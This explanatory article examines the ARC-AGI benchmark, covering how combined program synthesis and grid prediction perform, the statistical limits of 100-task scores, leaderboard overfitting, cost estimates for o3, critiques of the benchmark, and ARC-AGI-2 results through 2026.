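Combining program writing with grid prediction helps little if both methods solve the same tasks. Li and colleagues tested whether they do by training two models with the same architecture on the same synthetic puzzles, one to write the program and the other to predict the grid.

In the researchers' first experiments, one model failed most of the tasks that the other solved. Chance did not explain this difference, because when the researchers retrained the models from different random starting points, models of the same kind tended to solve the same tasks, while models of different kinds did not. Programs worked better for counting and for combining several operations. Direct prediction worked better for perceptual judgements, such as whether a shape is more horizontal or vertical.

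The researchers then scaled both models up and combined them with a simple rule. The solver samples up to 20,000 programs and uses one that reproduces every demonstration pair. If none does, it falls back on the predicted grid. Programs come first because only they can be checked. On the public evaluation set, the results were:

| Method | Solved |
|---|---|
| Program synthesis | 38% |
| Direct prediction with test-time training | 43% |
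| Both | 56.75% |

The combination can solve a task only if at least one of the methods does, so at least 13.75% of the tasks were solved only by programs, and at least 18.75% only by direct prediction.

But part of the difference came from weak training. Akyürek and colleagues found that the original predictor solved only 42.2% of the tasks that the program writer solved, and that the predictor solved 73.5% of them with their better test-time training. Adding the program writer still raised their score from 53% to 61.9% (62.8% in their results table).

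The gain from combining the methods also depends on the available computing power. To fit their system on the contest machine, Li and colleagues had to drop test-time training and sample only a few hundred programs. On the private set, the reduced system scored 4% with programs alone, 18% with direct prediction and 19% with both.

### Whether the top entries combined them

The competitors' own accounts do not support ARC Prize's statement that all the top scores of 2024 came from combining program synthesis and transduction. Of the leading entries on the two leaderboards, only the one under Akyürek's name clearly combined the two. Berman relied only on programs. The ARChitects wrote none, and MindsAI predicted grids directly. Cole and Osman explain that generating code did worse in early trials. Ouellette describes Barbadillo's entry as transductive too.

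The idea behind the claim has held up better. NVARC, a team that built on the ARChitects' 2024 entry, won the 2025 contest, which used ARC-AGI-2, with 24.03% on the private set. According to *The ARC of Progress towards AGI*, a 2026 survey, NVARC generated more than 100,000 practice puzzles by mixing concepts, and added TRM and a vote among its components.

Case and Danger then combined NVARC's neural solver with AlexNot, their program search. AlexNot processes all 240 hidden tasks in under five minutes on contest hardware, which leaves nearly all of the running time for NVARC. Together they scored 31.53% on the Kaggle leaderboard. The leaderboard and the final contest results use different tasks, so the gain over 24.03% is only approximately 7.5 points. The gain still suggests that even a weak program search can find answers that a much stronger neural solver misses.

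### How 2024 became the year of "test-time adaptation"

A better description of the 2024 entries is that they all did something new for each task, whether they searched for a program or trained a model. The term "test-time adaptation" now covers both approaches, but ARC Prize used it just once in the January 2025 text of the technical report, and only for the Latent Program Network by Clément Bonnet and Matthew Macfarlane.

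That network needs no hand-made DSL. It turns the demonstration pairs into a list of numbers that represents the rule. At test time it adjusts the list, but not the network's weights, so that the decoder reproduces the pairs more accurately. It then applies the adjusted list to the test input. The method searches, as program synthesis does, but in small numerical steps like those of training, so it doesn't fit neatly into either of the two main categories.

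The wider use came later in 2025. Chollet and colleagues defined test-time adaptation in the ARC-AGI-2 paper as search or gradient descent (the step-by-step adjustment used in training) at test time. They wrote that all the top teams of 2024 had used it, and referred readers to the 2024 report for the discussion. Chollet gave the same account in a talk in San Francisco on 16 June 2025, published as *The ARC Prize & How We Get to AGI*. The Decoder's *Francois Chollet on the end of scaling* reports that he called 2024 the pivotal year of the shift. The label is accurate, but the organisers applied it afterwards. It is also broad enough to include a chain of thought, so readers can learn little from it about how a particular solver works.

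### The forecast for products

ARC Prize expected test-time training to become popular in commercial products from 2026. It remained central in the contests, but the best-known products relied on other methods. Chollet and colleagues, reviewing 2025, describe commercial models that correct themselves in long chains of thought, and outside software that sends a model's answers back for revision. Neither requires changing the model's weights. One example of such software, by the company Poetiq, raised Gemini 3 Pro's score on ARC-AGI-2 from 31% to 54% and the cost per task from $0.81 to $31.

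The forecast therefore looks wrong so far, although companies disclose little about how their products run. One likely obstacle is that test-time training needs examples with known answers, which ordinary chatbot requests seldom contain. The benefit may also be smaller on other kinds of task. Akyürek and colleagues tried the method on BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of 27 mostly verbal reasoning tasks, with ten solved examples for each. The score rose 7.3 points, from 50.5% to 57.8%, compared with almost 29 points on the grid puzzles.

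## Judging what the scores show, and the second version of the test

A score on 100 hidden tasks is an estimate of how often a program would solve new tasks of the same kind. How much to trust it depends on the number of tasks, what the competitors already knew about them, and whether the tasks require the ability the organisers want to measure.

### What 100 tasks can measure

If a program solves each new task with probability *p*, the standard error of its score on *n* tasks is

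√(*p*(1 − *p*) / *n*)

MindsAI scored 55.5% on 100 tasks, which gives a standard error of 5 points, so the program's true success rate could plausibly be anywhere from 46% to 65%.

That is too coarse to separate MindsAI from the ARChitects, who scored 53.5%. Both programs took the same tasks, so the comparison depends only on the tasks that one solved and the other missed. The case that most favours MindsAI is that it solved everything the ARChitects solved and two tasks more. Even then, when two equally good programs differ on two tasks, there is a one in four chance that a given program solved both, so the order of the top two may well be luck.

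The rise from 33% to 55.5%, however, is unlikely to be due to chance alone. Even if the two records came from separate sets of tasks, the standard error of the difference would be about 7 points, and the rise is more than three times that. Its exact size is less certain, because a record is the best of many scores and the best score usually includes some luck. If a team enters 100 equally good versions of a program, and chance typically moves each score by 2 points, the top version will score about 5 points above the average.

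### Repeated use of the same tasks

ARC Prize admitted that it had not changed the private set since 2019. All four contests used the set for their running leaderboards, which had given competitors about 10,000 scores. The true number may be higher, since the 2024 contest alone drew 17,789 entries, though some may have crashed without a score.

Competitors can learn a little about the hidden tasks from each score. For example, a competitor can enter a program twice, once with an operation that completes symmetrical patterns and once without it. If the second score is a point lower, one hidden task probably needs that operation, and the competitor knows what to improve. Over thousands of entries, the programs can gradually become tailored to these particular 100 tasks, even though nobody sees a hidden grid.

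The semi-private set provides a rough check for inflation in the private scores, because the Kaggle contest gave no feedback on it. Chollet and colleagues list 56% there for the ARChitects' system, slightly above its private score, and 17% for icecuber's 2020 program, which had scored 20% on the private set. Neither result suggests much inflation, although random variation could mask a few points of it.

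### The 49% that nobody could have scored

The best entry of 2020 solved 20% of the private set. When the organisers pooled all of that year's entries, they found that 49% of the tasks had been solved by at least one team, and that these teams had all used some form of brute-force program search. ARC Prize concluded that exhaustive search can solve a large part of the set, and that this part therefore provides little information about general intelligence.

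That is a reasonable worry. But the organisers also wrote that brute force could technically have scored 49% in 2020, and the pooled results don't show that. The 49% counts a task as solved if any entry got it right, which only someone with the answers can check. A contestant has to choose two grids without knowing the answers. If ten programs produce ten different grids for a task and one is correct, the pooled count includes the task, but a contestant who picks two of the ten at random has a one in five chance of solving it.

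Checking programs against the demonstration pairs would remove some wrong grids, and voting would help too. Neither is reliable, because two programs can fit every pair and still produce different grids for the test input. Pooling the 2020 entries could therefore have produced a score of at least 20%, by using only the winner's answers, and at most 49%.

The same caution applies to a later figure. ARC Prize's *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024) reported that "a large ensemble" of low-compute Kaggle entries scored 81% on the private set, but did not explain how the ensemble chose its answers.

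The 49% figure also limits what we can conclude from the 2024 record. MindsAI must have solved at least six tasks that nobody solved in 2020, but the rest of its score could have come from tasks that brute force can solve.

### Public and hidden tasks

ARC Prize treated a public leaderboard score as overfit, meaning too closely tuned to the public tasks, if the public and semi-private results differed by more than 10 points. The second-placed entry, from Akyürek's team, scored 62.8% on the public tasks and 47.5% on the semi-private ones. That 15.3-point gap makes the entry overfit by the organisers' own rule, yet they printed the result without comment.

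The rule is crude, because the semi-private set has only 100 tasks and a program that is equally good on both sets would break the rule by chance about 7% of the time. A gap of 15.3 points would arise by chance less than 1% of the time, so it probably reflects a real difference in how well the program does on the two sets.

Tuning may explain the gap, but the hidden tasks may also be harder, as the organisers suspected from what they called anecdotal evidence. The ARChitects' entry had a similar gap, with 72.5% on public evaluation tasks. Greenblatt's program had no gap, and Berman's had one of about five points. If the hidden tasks were much harder for every kind of solver, Greenblatt's score should have dropped too. The systems with large gaps were trained on many artificial puzzles, which may resemble the public tasks more than the hidden ones, but four systems are too few to show which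 explanation is right.

### Whether progress had stalled

ARC Prize drew a much broader conclusion from these scores, attributing the record's slow rise before 2024 to "lack of progress towards AGI". The organisers believed AI systems had grown and memorised more without becoming more general.

The scores give this claim some support. No deep learning entry scored above 1% in the 2020 contest, GPT-3 scored zero, and GPT-4o, prompted directly, scored only 5% in 2024. But inferring "no progress towards AGI" from "no progress on ARC-AGI-1" assumes that the test can represent generality as a whole. That is a small assumption for anyone who accepts Chollet's definition of intelligence, but anyone who thinks a system became more general when it learned to translate, write code and answer questions about pictures will reject it.

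Scores apparently also rose slowly partly because people put little effort into the puzzles. The earlier contests offered at most $100,000. Once the prize fund passed a million dollars, the record rose 22.5 percentage points in five months, and GPT-4o went from 5% to 43% when Greenblatt wrote better software around it.

### What an unclaimed prize proves

The 2024 report ends with a stronger statement: that the puzzles survived five months with a $600,000 prize on offer "is strong evidence that the solution does not yet exist". The strength of such evidence depends on a ratio:

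P(nobody claims the prize | a solution exists) / P(nobody claims the prize | no solution exists)

The lower term is 1, so the evidence is strong only if the upper term is small, that is, if anyone who had a solution would very probably have entered it.

That is plausible for independent researchers but not for a large AI company. Its models could not run offline on one old graphics processor, the rules required open code, and $600,000 is little money to such a company. A few pages earlier, ARC Prize conceded that its smaller prizes would not persuade such companies to share their work. The ratio is close to 1 for solutions at these companies, so the unclaimed prize is hardly evidence.

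On 20 December 2024, fifteen days after the report appeared, OpenAI announced o3. A preview version had scored 75.7% on the semi-private set, and 87.5% with 172 times as much compute. Later accounts round the higher score to 88%. The January 2025 revision of the report kept the sentence about the missing solution.

The sentence is still true in a narrower form, because o3 was not eligible for the prize. The organisers could test it only on the semi-private set, and OpenAI did not publish the model. The cheaper configuration scored below 85%, and the other used far more computing than the contest allowed. The contest had also closed in November. ARC Prize said the competition would continue until there was a "high-efficiency, open-source solution", and o3 met neither condition.

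Nor do 100 tasks prove that o3 could reliably exceed 85%. The standard error of 87.5% is 3.3 points.

Published estimates of o3's cost per task vary widely. Chollet and colleagues give $200 for the cheaper run and $20,000 for the more expensive one, while ARC Prize's revised table gives $26 and $4,560. Most of the difference comes from the token prices used. OpenAI had set no price for o3, so the organisers used the prices of its other models. The first version of the table, quoted in Willison (2024), *OpenAI o3 breakthrough high score on ARC-AGI-PUB*, listed $6,677 for the cheaper run on the 400 public tasks. That run used 111 million tokens, so the price was about $60 per million. The organisers later switched to the price of o1-pro, about $600 per million, and then to that of o3-pro, $80. The cheaper run on the semi-private set used 335,000 tokens per task, which comes to $201 at the o1-pro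 price and $27 at the o3-pro price. None of the three prices produces the $20,000 estimate for the more expensive run.

OpenAI's o3 is also hard to compare with the other entries. OpenAI had trained the preview on 75% of the public training tasks, and the organisers had no version without that training to test beside it. The model OpenAI released in April 2025 differed from the preview, and scored 53% at its medium setting.

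### Mitchell's criticism

Melanie Mitchell, a computer scientist at the Santa Fe Institute, doubts that a correct grid shows that a program understands the rule, because it can get the right answer by applying the wrong one. For example, if the test input of the mirror task happened to be symmetric about its diagonal, a program that gave the grid a quarter turn would score full marks. Mitchell built ConceptARC (2023) with Arseny Moskvichev and Victor Odouard to test each of 16 ideas, such as "inside and outside", with a group of varied tasks. A solver that has only found a shortcut should fail some of them.

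After the o3 result, Mitchell also objected that solving the puzzles with enormous amounts of computing defeats their purpose, because people use abstractions to save effort.

In ARC Prize's account of o3, Chollet conceded that the test is "not an acid test for AGI", that o3 still failed some very easy tasks, and that a person would solve a task for about $5. But he denied that o3 had merely used brute force. He argued that no amount of computing would have brought GPT-4 to the same score, so o3 must have had a new ability to adapt.

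Both positions can be right, since one is about how much a model can do and the other is about how it does it. Mitchell and colleagues examined the second question in a 2025 study of ConceptARC by asking models to state their rule as well as draw the grid. Given the grids as text, some models matched people's accuracy, but their stated rules relied on surface features more often than people's did. The official ARC-AGI score doesn't measure that difference because it depends only on the grid a model draws.

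### How ARC-AGI-2 answers the faults

The organisers had listed most of these faults in the 2024 report and promised a second version of the test in the same format. They released ARC-AGI-2 in March 2025.

| Fault of ARC-AGI-1 | Change in ARC-AGI-2 |
|---|---|
| The same 100 tasks served the running leaderboard and the final ranking | 120 semi-private tasks for the leaderboard, 120 private ones for the ranking |
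| Two people had tried the private tasks | 407 people tested candidate tasks |
| The subsets seemed to differ in difficulty | Average human success differs by at most one point between the evaluation sets |
| Brute force solved up to half of the tasks | Tasks combine several rules or steps |

Separating the semi-private and private sets is the most effective fix. According to Chollet and colleagues, competitors see only their semi-private score during the contest and learn their private score after publishing their code. They can still tune a program to the leaderboard, but this helps their final ranking only if the improvement carries over to the private set.

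The promised increase from 100 tasks to 120 would make the scores only slightly more precise. At a score of 50%, it would cut the standard error from 5.0 points to 4.6, and reaching 2.5 would take 400 tasks. Partial credit also reduces the error slightly. *Rules, Traces and Routing Statistics* (2026) explains that a task with two test inputs gives half a point for one correct answer.

The human study was a real improvement on relying on two testers. Participants sat in a conference room, usually in San Diego, for 90 minutes. They received $115 to $150, plus $5 for each task they solved. They made 13,405 attempts on 1,848 test inputs and succeeded in 62% of them, typically in a little over two minutes. Neither occupation nor experience with programming or puzzles clearly predicted who did well.

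Chollet and colleagues stress that at least two people solved each task in the evaluation sets, but this was guaranteed because the organisers discarded any task that fewer than two people could solve. On the remaining tasks, people succeeded in 66% of their attempts, with an attempt defined as looking at a test input for more than five seconds. The contest's 85% target is therefore well above what an average tester achieved.

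Matching the sets by human success makes scores easier to compare, but the sets may still differ in difficulty for a program. The organisers put most of their newly written tasks into the hidden sets and left previously published tasks, which a model may have been trained on, in the public set.

The designers made the rules longer and more dependent on context so that the tasks would be harder to solve by brute force. In one task, the solver has to crop the grid to a frame, resize the coloured shapes and fit each into a hole with the same outline. In another, the colour of a shape's border determines which side to stack it on. With the 50 operations from the earlier example, there are 39 trillion possible eight-step programs to search, compared with 6.25 million four-step programs.

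The old solvers scored far lower on the second version of the test. On the semi-private sets, the ARChitects' 2024 system fell from 56% to 2.5%, icecuber's from 17% to 1.6%, and the released o3 at its medium setting from 53% to 3%. A score of 2.5% is only three tasks out of 120, and Chollet and colleagues regard anything under 5% as noise, so these scores can't be used to rank the three systems. They do show that little of the 2024 progress carried over to longer rules. People also slowed down, from near-instant answers on many of the old tasks to an average of 2.7 minutes, but they still solved most of the tasks they tried.

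The new tasks did not shut out search entirely, as the 13.33% that Case and Danger's AlexNot scored on the public ones shows.

### The results of 2025 and 2026

In the 2025 contest, 1,455 teams competed for a $700,000 grand prize, which again required a score of 85%. NVARC came first with 24.03%, far below that threshold. The ARChitects came second with 16.53%, using a new system, and MindsAI came third with 12.64%.

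Commercial models were scoring higher by then, but the organisers found reason to distrust part of the improvement. They tested Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think with prompts that contained only digits and did not mention ARC or colours. In its reasoning, the model wrote "Target is Green (3)" and called 6 magenta, which are the colours ARC's display assigns to those digits. Chollet and colleagues concluded that the model had been trained on a good deal of ARC data.

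Chollet and colleagues call the problem knowledge overfitting. Practice on public tasks can help a model solve similar hidden ones it has never seen, if it can also reason well enough to adapt what it learned. This practice increases the experience term in Chollet's fraction, so the same score is evidence of less intelligence. The evidence from Gemini is suggestive at most. Having learned the colour code is very different from having learned the answers, and Chollet and colleagues say they cannot measure how much it helped or tell whether Google trained on the data deliberately.

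One of the repairs, carefully matching the public and hidden sets in difficulty, may have made this worse. Chollet and colleagues note that the danger is greatest when the public and hidden tasks are very alike. Making public scores better predictors of hidden scores is also likely to make the public tasks more useful as practice.

In the same paper, in January 2026, they judged that open systems needed only engineering to reach 85% on these puzzles, but that doing so efficiently still required new science. The judgment about engineering proved right within the year. Faisal reports that four teams passed 85% in the results of 4 December 2026, with Yi-Chia Chen first at 91.25% on the private set. EconoTimes' *Chen’s ARC-AGI System Records 91.25% in Offline Puzzle Test* (2026) also names Chen as the winner of the first ARC-AGI grand prize.

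According to ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-2 Competition*, the grand prize would go to the top score because this was the last official contest with these puzzles, so the award alone would prove little. But Chen's score of 91.25%, or 109.5 of 120 tasks, has a standard error of 2.6 points, so chance would not easily explain its margin over 85%. The program also met the conditions that o3 had not, since it ran offline within the contest's limits and the winners published their code.

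It is less clear how much of the winning programs' success came from practice on ARC-like puzzles. At least one leading competitor, Frieder, built on a large pretrained model, which may have learned the public tasks during pretraining, as Gemini seems to have done. A far smaller model, with 76 million parameters and no such pretraining, scored 35.69% on the running leaderboard, which would have been remarkable a year earlier but is well short of 85%.

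The organisers' next test, ARC-AGI-3, replaced the grids with small video games without instructions. The Decoder reported that when the test launched in March 2026, people had solved all 135 games, while every leading model scored below 1%. Faisal writes that by December, Claude Fable 5.2 had reached 81.2% under the standard test conditions, and GPT-6.2 Astra had scored 100% with software that let it keep its reasoning between moves.
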